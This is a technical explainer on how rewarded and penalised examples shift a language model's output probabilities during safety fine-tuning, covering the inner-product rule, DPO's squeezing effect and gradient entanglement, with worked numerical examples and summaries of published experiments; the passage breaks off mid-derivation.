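# How rewarded and penalised examples change a language model, and what this means for safety training

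## How a gradient step changes the probability of a response

Safety training comes late in the making of a language model, when the model can already write fluently on most subjects, including some its developers don't want it to write about. Developers train it to refuse requests for things like working malware or a nerve agent recipe. Some training examples reward a response, which makes the model more likely to write it, and others penalise a response, which makes the model less likely to write it. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of such training as models that are "more helpful and less harmful".

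Developers test the model on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and on harmless requests, which it should answer usefully. They need both scores, because a model that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt gets 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, while a model that complies with everything gets the reverse. A milder form of refusing everything is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. It is hard to make unsafe responses less likely without also making useful ones less likely. Whether training achieves this depends on how a single training step changes the probabilities of all the responses outside the training data.

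### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $\pi$, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

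$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising the first logit increases the total, so the other two probabilities fall even though their logits have not changed.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard result for how the log-probability of a token $y$ depends on each logit. The derivative is $1 - \pi(y)$ for the token's own logit and $-\pi(j)$ for the logit of every other token $j$. For the first token above, the derivatives are +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. An unlikely token has a derivative close to 1 on its own logit, while a near-certain token has derivatives close to zero on every logit.

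A response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. Products of hundreds of numbers below one get absurdly small, so everyone works with logarithms. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the log-probability of the response is the sum

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each make a response with probability of about 0.001 and a log-probability of −6.93. Adding 0.1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 1.105.

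### The inner-product rule

The logits come out of a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. Fine-tuning means changing these parameters in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient: the gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ rises as that parameter increases. To reward $y$, the training program moves the parameters a little way along this list:

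$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Now pick any other response $y'$. For a small move, the change in a smooth function is roughly its own gradient multiplied, entry by entry, with the move, and then summed. The move here is $\eta \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, so

$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla \log \pi(y'), \nabla \log \pi(y) \rangle$$

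The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of those entry-by-entry products. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) starts its analysis from this expansion, and *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting training data, applies it to losses. If $y'$ is $y$ itself, the inner product is a squared length and can't be negative, so the probability of the rewarded response goes up. A penalty on $y$ subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, which reverses the sign of each change in probability.

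A made-up model with two parameters illustrates the calculation. The gradient for $y$ is (3, 1), the step size is 0.01, and we track three other responses, A, B and C.

| Response | Gradient | Inner product with (3, 1) | Change in log-probability if $y$ is rewarded | Change if $y$ is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | (3, 1) | 10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| A | (2, 1) | 7 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| B | (1, −2) | 1 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
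| C | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The penalty on $y$ has made C more likely, although C appears nowhere in the training data.

The derivation also holds when $y'$ and $y$ answer different prompts. A step that rewards a refusal to explain pipe bombs also changes the probability of a refusal to explain pipe fittings, by an amount that depends on the two gradients. The two tests can't be handled separately because every step taken to improve results on the first has some effect on the second.

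In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) expand the inner product into a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each pair contributes the product of the two tokens' logit derivatives, given above, and a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how far the same parameters control the logits in both places. Ren and Sutherland treat this kernel as the model's measure of similarity between inputs. Because these terms are multiplied, a token that the model already predicts with near certainty adds very little, whatever the kernel is, and two passages that depend on largely different parameters barely affect each other.

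The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one before and after the step, so the average of the gradients $\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)$, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly zero. To first order, the changes in log-probability therefore also have a weighted average of zero. If one response becomes more likely, others must become less likely, and the inner products determine which.

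### Where the rule stops being reliable

The rule is an approximation for small steps. Chlon and Huang give the exact version, which adds a remainder that depends on the curvature of $\log \pi(y')$ along the step and carries a factor of $\eta^2$. If $\kappa$ is an upper limit on that curvature, the rule is certain to get the direction right only when the inner product is larger in size than

$$\frac{\kappa \eta}{2} \, \lVert \nabla \log \pi(y) \rVert^2$$

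In the toy model this threshold is $0.05\kappa$. The rule is guaranteed to give the right sign for response A, whose inner product is 7, as long as the curvature $\kappa$ stays below 140, but for response B the guarantee ends at 20. The rule is least reliable for responses whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to that of the trained response, and the only remedy is a smaller step size.

A bigger problem is that hardly anybody trains large models with plain gradient steps. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the optimisers behind 28 leading language models, and wherever a developer had disclosed the one used in pre-training, it was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) works out what this does to the inner product, if the scaling stays frozen for the step. With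 $g$ and $g'$ for the two gradients, it turns into

$$\sum_j \frac{g'_j \, g_j}{\sqrt{s_j} + \epsilon}$$

where $s_j$ is the running measure for parameter $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This can flip a sign. On Adam's very first step the scaling factor equals the size of the current gradient, so the move along (3, 1) becomes a move along (1, 1). Response B then has an inner product of −1 where it used to have +1, and it falls when $y$ is rewarded. The rewarded response itself still rises, because every term in its own sum is positive or zero.

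After the first step, each Adam update depends on the entire history of gradients, as *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) points out, and early in training the method is close to one that uses only the signs of the gradients. *OptiSelect* (2026) argues that every optimiser has its own geometry of influence between examples, and that the plain inner product is exact only for plain stochastic gradient descent. The simple rule is still a good guide to the mechanism, but it is a poor way to forecast what a particular production run will do to a particular response.

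Gradients depend on the parameters, so they change over thousands of training steps, and two responses whose probabilities rise together at the start may later move in different directions. The total change is the sum of the changes at each step, each with its own inner product. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models. They make the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable.

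### Three losses and their gradients

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The simplest one in safety training belongs to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers supply a prompt and a good response $y^+$, such as a refusal of a harmful request or a decent answer to a harmless one:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

A step that lowers this loss adds $\eta \, \nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ to the parameters, which is the reward step above. SFT has only this positive gradient, so a bad response becomes less likely only as a side effect of making $y^+$ more likely.

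Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pushes down as well. It works on pairs: a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model from which preference training starts. A penalty with strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, keeps the trained model near it. The ideal solution to this problem has a known form, with probabilities proportional to

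$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward of a response as $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two rewards and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, and the reward function disappears from the problem altogether.

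Write $M$ for the margin, $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The loss for one pair and its gradient are then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (M - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma\big(-\beta (M - M_{\text{ref}})\big) \, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-)\big]$$

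The square bracket contains a reward for one response and a penalty for the other. The factor in front is a weight that shrinks as training succeeds. At the start, the model and its reference assign the same probabilities, so the sigmoid term is $\sigma(0)$, or one half, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the weight is 0.05. Once the margin has grown by 20, the weight has fallen to about 0.012. Yuan and colleagues show that a family of related losses has this structure, with different weights on the same two gradients.

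In reinforcement learning the model writes the response itself, and a reward function scores it. Training tries to raise the average reward, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

which is the policy gradient. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses that the model samples. Most systems subtract a baseline from the reward first and use the difference, the advantage $A$. This costs nothing on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero. It does change which samples count as penalised. A response that earns a reward of 0.6 gets a negative gradient if the baseline is 0.8 and a positive one if it is 0.4. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes its baseline from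 the other responses sampled for the same prompt. The reference model can appear here too, through a deduction from the reward when the model drifts away from it.

### One update, different weights

For all three methods, a plain gradient step on a batch of responses has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \sum_i w_i \, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

and the effect on any other response $y'$ is the sum of the inner products of its gradient with these gradients, each multiplied by its weight $w_i$ and by $\eta$.

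| Method | Where the responses come from | Weight on each |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations by people or other models | +1 |
| DPO | Ready-made pairs | $+\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ for the preferred response, $-\beta\sigma(\cdot)$ for the dispreferred one |
| Policy gradient | Samples from the model during training | The advantage $A$, positive or negative |

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, classifies the methods in much the same way, by data source and by what it calls the gradient coefficient. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) present similar schemes. Real implementations include extra steps, such as averaging over the length of a response or cutting off very large updates, which change the weights but not the form.

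SFT can be written as a policy gradient, but this does not give improbable demonstrations extra weight. *InfoSFT* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a reward of $1/\pi(y^+ \mid x)$ for the demonstrated response and zero for all other responses. The model would sample the demonstrated response with probability $\pi(y^+ \mid x)$, so the two factors cancel and the weight is again 1. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes this point for single tokens, and adds that rewriting the formula does not turn the demonstrations into text that the model would have produced.

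Training is on-policy when the responses are samples from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. The policy gradient is on-policy by definition, and SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy. Whether DPO is close to on-policy depends on where its response pairs come from. In the original recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference model. Training starts from that same model, so the pairs are on-policy at the first step and become less so as the trained model changes. Many developers instead reuse public preference data. If the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

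The effect of a penalty depends heavily on where the response came from. An on-policy method seldom penalises a response that the model would almost never write, because it has to sample the response from the model first. An off-policy pair can contain such responses, and Ren and Sutherland expect both responses in the pair to lie in regions where the model assigns little probability. The DPO weight doesn't correct for this, because it depends on the margin and not on how unlikely the dispreferred response already is. If a token in that response has a probability of 0.001, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.999, so the penalty pushes that logit down at almost full strength even though the token has almost no probability left to lose.

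## What a penalty does to the outputs that were not penalised

A penalty on one token also changes the logits of all the others. If the token was already rare, most of the probability that moves comes from outputs that nobody penalised. In safety training, one of those outputs may be the refusal.

### The logit gradient

The logit derivatives from the previous section follow from taking the logarithm of the softmax:

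$$\log \pi(y) = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term has the derivative $\pi(j)$ with respect to $z_j$, so the gradient over all the logits is

$$\nabla_z \log \pi(y) = e_y - \pi$$

Here $e_y$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the list of predicted probabilities. A penalty on $y$ moves the logits in the opposite direction:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,(\pi - e_y)$$

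The logit of the penalised token falls by $\eta(1-\pi(y))$, and the logit of every other token rises by $\eta$ times that token's probability. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.70 therefore rises seventy times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.01, whether or not the more probable token is a good one to write.

A higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the softmax total changes too. To first order, the log-probability of token $i$ changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by probability. Write $S$ for the sum of all the squared probabilities, $\sum_j \pi(j)^2$. For any token $i$ other than $y$, the penalty gives

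$$\Delta \log \pi(i) \approx \eta\,\big[\pi(i) - (S - \pi(y))\big]$$

So token $i$ becomes more likely only if $\pi(i) > S - \pi(y)$.

The quantity $S$ is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same token. It is close to 1 if one token dominates, and $1/V$ if the model spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens. If the spread is even, $S$ equals $\pi(y)$, so the threshold is zero and all the other tokens gain probability. If the distribution is peaked and the penalised token is rare, the threshold is almost $S$, and very few tokens have a probability above it.

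### Three updates to the same four outputs

Suppose a model has four possible outputs for a harmful request. It complies with probability 0.70, refuses with 0.20, deflects with 0.09, and produces a rare harmful phrasing with 0.01. Suppose also that each output is a single token whose logit can move freely, and that training takes one step of size 1.

| Output | Before | After a penalty on the rare phrasing | After a penalty on "comply" | After a reward for "refuse" |
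|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Deflect | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rare harmful phrasing | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

The penalty makes the rare phrasing less likely, as intended, but makes the model worse overall. $S$ is 0.538, so the threshold is 0.528, and only "comply" is above it. "Comply" gains about 0.103 in probability, of which 0.008 comes from the penalised phrasing. The rest comes from "refuse", which loses 0.061, and "deflect", which loses 0.034. Two more identical penalties would raise "comply" to 0.95 and lower "refuse" to below 0.04.

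A penalty on "comply" has a threshold of −0.16. Every token is above this threshold, so refusing becomes more likely, and the rare harmful phrasing also becomes slightly more likely.

A reward flips the signs, so any token other than the rewarded one becomes more likely if its probability is *below* $S - \pi(y)$. Rewarding "refuse" therefore makes "comply" less likely and the rare phrasing slightly more likely. In this example the reward is the best way to get more refusals, but it does nothing to remove the text the developer was worried about.

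The inequality is exact only for small steps, and a step of size 1 is large. For the penalty on the rare phrasing, the exact threshold is 0.563 instead of 0.528, which does not change the outcome.

### Splitting a step into three factors

In a real network the logits share parameters, so they can't move freely. Ren and Sutherland handle this by splitting the effect of a step into three factors. Let $x_u$ be the input used for the update, and $x_o$ an input on which we observe the result. For an output of one token,

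$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A \, K \, G$$

The rightmost term, $G$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. It is $\pi - e_y$ for a reward and $e_y - \pi$ for a penalty. It sets the direction and strength of the push.

$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel from the previous section, the product of the parameter gradients of the logits at $x_o$ and at $x_u$. Each entry measures how far one logit at $x_o$ moves when the step pushes on one logit at $x_u$. The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting the $\pi$-weighted average of the logit changes.

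Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step that teaches it to label an image as a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking images of a 9, and hardly affects images that look different. For language models, the formula also sums over the token positions of the training response. DPO has two such sums, one for the preferred response and one for the dispreferred response, each with its own kernel.

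The four-output example assumed that the kernel $K$ was the identity matrix, and a different kernel can reverse its result. Suppose the rare phrasing and "comply" share parameters, so that a push of 1 on either logit also moves the other by 0.8. Penalising the rare phrasing then lowers the probability of "comply" to 0.65 and raises the probability of refusing from 0.20 to 0.25. With a coupling of 0.5, the two effects nearly cancel and refusing stays at 0.20. Whether a penalty on harmful text helps or hurts therefore depends on how strongly the network couples that text to its usual way of complying.

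Measuring the kernel directly takes a lot of computation, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of positions. Ren and Sutherland computed it in full only for the digit classifier, where its size changed during training but the ranking of digits by mutual influence stayed fairly stable. For language models, they tracked a lower bound on its size, inferred from observed changes in log-probability, and found similar stability.

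### What is guaranteed and what is only a trend

A penalty on an unlikely output moves probability to the most likely output and away from nearly all others, as in the four-output example. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and they prove part of it for logistic regression, in which a fixed network turns the input into a vector of features and training changes only the final layer. The kernel is then the identity matrix multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector, so the logits behave as they did in the example. The effective step size is the learning rate times that squared length, so a small learning rate can still produce a large change in the logits.

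The proof shows that, at any step size, the penalised output becomes less likely and the most likely of the other outputs becomes more likely. Only the penalised output's logit falls, so its probability falls relative to that of every other output. The logit of the most likely remaining output rises the most, so its probability must rise, because it increases relative to the penalised output's and does not fall relative to any other's.

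Ren and Sutherland list it as a guarantee that the probability lost by the penalised output is "largely" squeezed into the top output, but they prove only that the top output gains some probability. If the distribution is flat, the top output gains no more than any other unpenalised output.

They describe the rest as trends:

- Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The squeeze is stronger if the distribution is more peaked.
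- The squeeze is stronger if the penalised output is less likely.

In the free-logit model, the inequality accounts for all of these. A more peaked distribution has a larger $S$, and a rarer penalised output has a smaller $\pi(y)$. Either one raises the threshold that another output must exceed to gain probability. More than one output can exceed it. For example, if three outputs have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the penalised output has a probability near zero, the threshold is about $S = 0.345$, so the top two both gain.

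Ren and Sutherland also ran a simulation with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, a penalty on one class spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then gave classes 5 to 11 most of the probability, with class 11 the most likely. A penalty on class 11 mostly raised the probability of classes 6, 9 and 10. A penalty on class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, made class 11 much more likely and lowered the probability of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

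### Why off-policy DPO is most exposed

The simulated penalty on class 11 resembles on-policy training, and the penalty on class 42 resembles DPO on a dataset collected elsewhere. Pretrained language models usually give most of their probability to a few of the tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. The dispreferred tokens in an off-policy pair are often unlikely to begin with, and training makes them even less likely. Conditions therefore increasingly favour squeezing as DPO continues, although the shrinking DPO weight works against this once the margin is large.

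Common training practices give some protection against a penalty's effects on other outputs. Ren and Sutherland note that developers typically use a smaller learning rate for DPO than for SFT, and that several variants of DPO limit the strength of the penalty.

### What happened in language models

To test their account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion, all very small by current standards. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, most of which never appeared in training. These included paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences, and the words of the preferred response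 in random order.

In the SFT baseline, the preferred response kept getting more likely. Paraphrases and other fluent English rose slightly at first and then declined, while scrambled words declined from the start. Similar text rises at first because it gets some of the upward push through the kernel, but this push fades as the errors on the training responses shrink. The model also became steadily more likely to answer a prompt with the preferred response to a different training question, even when that response didn't fit. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a cause of some hallucinations.

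Under DPO the margin between the preferred and dispreferred responses grew as intended, but both responses eventually became less likely, and so did their paraphrases. The differences between the curves fit the decomposition: the preferred response lost likelihood more slowly than its own paraphrases, the dispreferred response lost it faster than its own, and paraphrases of the preferred response lost less than those of the dispreferred one.

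Some other outputs had to become more likely, and Ren and Sutherland looked for them. At each position in the preferred response, they took the token with the highest probability under the current model, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response from about −130 to −90.

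The top tokens don't form a text that the model would write, because each one follows the words of the preferred response rather than the previous top token. The total measures how peaked the predictions are. Anything that sharpened the predictions would raise it, and SFT also raised it, though more slowly. The result is consistent with the squeezing effect but doesn't establish it as the cause.

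A better test varied the length of SFT before DPO (0, 1 or 10 epochs), with the same learning rate in both stages. Longer SFT should make the model's distribution more peaked and the dispreferred responses less likely, and both changes should strengthen the squeeze. The probabilities of the tracked responses did fall faster in DPO after longer SFT. Even the probability of scrambled words fell much faster than it had under SFT, which is hard to explain by similarity to the penalised text because scrambled words resemble neither response in the pair.

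A model squeezed like this doesn't necessarily write better answers, because the token it favoured before training may not be a good one. Ren and Sutherland connect the effect to degeneration, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same phrases. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives examples from these experiments, including a reply that thanks the user over and over.

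### Making the dispreferred response likely first

If penalising unlikely text does the most damage to other outputs, one remedy is to make that text likely first. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both responses in each pair, followed by standard DPO. They tested this on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two epochs of SFT on Anthropic-HH data. Two other language models compared answers from the modified and standard recipes on about 1,000 test prompts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the modified recipe won.

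| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, which is unsurprising because it had just been trained to write the worse answers. After DPO, it was ahead on every comparison, though the size of its lead varied by judge. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 51.5% win rate from Claude as judge is indistinguishable from a tie, but the win rates at four epochs are well above 50%.

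The training curves support the proposed mechanism. The total for the top tokens dropped sharply when DPO began, because the penalties now applied to likely text. It ended lower than under the standard recipe, and the other tracked responses fell more slowly. However, the modified recipe doubles the amount of SFT data, and there was no control with an equal amount of extra text of another kind. The comparison also left out degenerate replies, the symptom the modified recipe should reduce most, though Ren reports that they were less common with it.

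In safety training, this remedy could teach the model to write working instructions for something dangerous, because the dispreferred response may contain them. Ren acknowledges this problem and considers the method generally safe if the dispreferred response is only slightly worse than the preferred one, but he questions whether DPO can reliably undo the first stage if the text is harmful. He suggests, but doesn't test, two alternatives: cutting out the sensitive parts before SFT, or training on a varied set of acceptable answers so that the model's distribution is flatter when the penalties begin.

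### Weakening the penalty instead

The opposite approach leaves the unlikely text alone and reduces the penalty on it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, tried this on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, with 72 billion parameters. They multiply the dispreferred response's term in the DPO loss by a "cooling weight":

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

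Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the dispreferred response, and the developer chooses $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$. If the floor is −3 and $\tau$ is 1, a response averaging −1 per token gets a weight of 0.88, and one averaging −7 gets 0.02. Unlike the standard DPO weight, this one depends directly on how unlikely the dispreferred response is.

On image captioning, Zhang and colleagues found that plain DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, compared with 50–60% for their method. Plain DPO also raised calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.25, while their method kept it at 0.08–0.10. Their method's captions scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, against 136.9 for plain DPO.

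This is decent evidence that the sharpening also happens in much larger models than Ren and Sutherland used. It is weaker evidence for the cooling weight. Zhang and colleagues call the weight the main driver of their gains, but replacing it with a constant lowered the CIDEr score by only 1.1 points. Training on the easiest dispreferred responses, which the full method filters out, lowered the score by 5.2 points, and omitting a modified SFT stage lowered it by 5.0.

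It is also unclear what that SFT stage does. According to the text, it stops the model from suppressing dispreferred responses too much, but the printed formula penalises them for being too *likely*. By the inequality above, a penalty on likely outputs would also flatten the distribution, so the formula might work for a reason other than the one given. Zhang and colleagues also use "squeezing effect" for any sharpening, including the kind that SFT produces without penalties. Their experiments cover captions and visual questions but don't measure refusals.

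### When a reward and a penalty act together

The logistic regression proof considers a penalty on its own, but DPO always pairs it with a reward. If both act on the same position with equal weight, the squeeze disappears. Adding the two logit changes gives

$$\eta\,(e_{y^+} - \pi) - \eta\,(e_{y^-} - \pi) = \eta\,(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

The $\pi$ terms cancel, so only the logits of the rewarded and penalised tokens change. In the four-output example, rewarding "refuse" while penalising the rare phrasing raises the probability of refusing to 0.41 and lowers the rare phrasing to 0.003 and "comply" to 0.52, all of which the developer wanted.

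The reward can cancel the penalty only while the two responses share the same context, up to and including the first token at which they differ. If the preferred response starts with "Sorry" and the dispreferred one with "Sure", the reward and the penalty both act on the prediction of that first token. At every later position of the dispreferred response, the penalty acts without a reward to cancel it. This directly affects only how the model continues a response that has already begun with "Sure". It also affects other responses through the kernel. According to Ren, the size of that effect depends on how strong the squeeze is, how similar the contexts are, and how confident the model already is in the other response.

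Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs when penalties are paired with rewards. He used a very small model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and trained it on random sequences so that there was no pattern to learn. With rewards alone, the predictions became flatter. With equal numbers of rewards and penalties, they became more peaked. Ren summarises this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite", meaning that rewards raise the probability of many different tokens, while penalties on many different tokens keep raising the probability of whichever token is already most likely.

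That may be right, but the toy result has another possible explanation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Some tokens will appear more often in the rewarded sequence than in the penalised one by chance. Because the $\pi$ terms mostly cancel, nothing pulls the logits back together, so repeated training on these chance differences would also sharpen the predictions.

Ren uses the same idea to explain why even preferred responses become less likely under DPO. The reward for a preferred response pushes its probability up strongly, and the penalty on its partner pushes it down more weakly. The penalty in every other pair also pushes it down slightly. In a dataset of 5,000 pairs there are 4,999 of these small pushes, and together they can outweigh the reward. This explanation assumes that the two responses in a pair have a limited effect on each other, which becomes doubtful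 when their wording is nearly the same.

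## Why preferred and dispreferred responses rise and fall together

In Ren's explanation, small effects from thousands of other pairs add up. But if the two responses in a pair have similar wording, the penalty on the dispreferred one can alone make the preferred one less likely. Yuan and colleagues worked out when this happens. They call the mechanism gradient entanglement, meaning that the change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient.

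### Two equations for a DPO step

Let $g^+$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ and $g^-$ the gradient of $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times the DPO weight and is always positive. Applying the inner-product rule to each response gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big)$$

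$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\,\big(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \lVert g^- \rVert^2\big)$$

The squared length, or squared norm, of each response's own gradient moves that response in the intended direction. A positive inner product works against both: the penalty on the dispreferred response pulls the preferred one down, and the reward for the preferred response pulls the dispreferred one up. What happens depends on how the inner product compares with the two squared norms. Suppose $y^+$ is a refusal and $y^-$ a harmful answer, and measure the changes in units of $C$:

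| $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^- \rVert^2$ | Inner product | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

When the inner product of the two gradients is 2, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely, as the developer intended. Raising the inner product to 5 makes both responses less likely. If it is 5 but the refusal has the larger gradient, both become more likely, even though the step penalises the harmful answer.

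The margin grows in every row, and this is no accident. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\Delta M \approx C\,\big(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - 2\langle g^+, g^- \rangle + \lVert g^- \rVert^2\big) = C\,\lVert g^+ - g^- \rVert^2$$

which can't be negative. A small step therefore never makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely at the same time. But the DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it improves equally whether the two log-probabilities change by −1 and −4 or by +4 and +1. A developer who watches only the loss won't notice the difference.

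Dividing by the norms turns the conditions into upper limits on the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which runs from −1 to 1. The preferred response rises only if the cosine is below $\lVert g^+ \rVert / \lVert g^- \rVert$, and the dispreferred response falls only if the cosine is below the inverse of that ratio. One of the two limits is always at least 1, so the response with the larger gradient moves the right way. With squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the cosine is 0.83, which is above the refusal's limit of 0.67, so the refusal moves the wrong way.

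Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred response had the larger gradient, which is the condition for the probabilities of both responses to fall. Off-policy pairs probably encourage this, because unlikely tokens have large logit derivatives. The imbalance may well grow as DPO continues.

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the terms of the equations while a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained with DPO. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then declined. The bracketed term in the first equation changed from positive to negative, as it should if the equation describes the training. The corresponding term for the dispreferred responses stayed negative, and those responses kept getting less likely.

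### Probabilities and log-probabilities

For a small step, the change in a response's probability is its change in log-probability multiplied by its current probability. Jian and colleagues use this form and claim that the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses never shrinks. Their proof relies on an inequality whose direction is wrong whenever the inner product is positive, which is the case of interest.

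The guarantee about the margin holds only for log-probabilities, as the second row of the table shows. Suppose the refusal has a probability of 0.10 and the harmful answer 0.01. Their log-probabilities change by −1 and −4 units, so the refusal loses 0.10 units of probability and the harmful answer loses 0.04. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's grows, but the difference between them shrinks.

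When both responses become less likely, other responses must gain. Jian and colleagues state as a theorem that the probability flows mainly to the model's most likely output. That agrees with the squeezing effect, but it can't be true in general. If $g^*$ is the gradient of the most likely output, its log-probability changes by about

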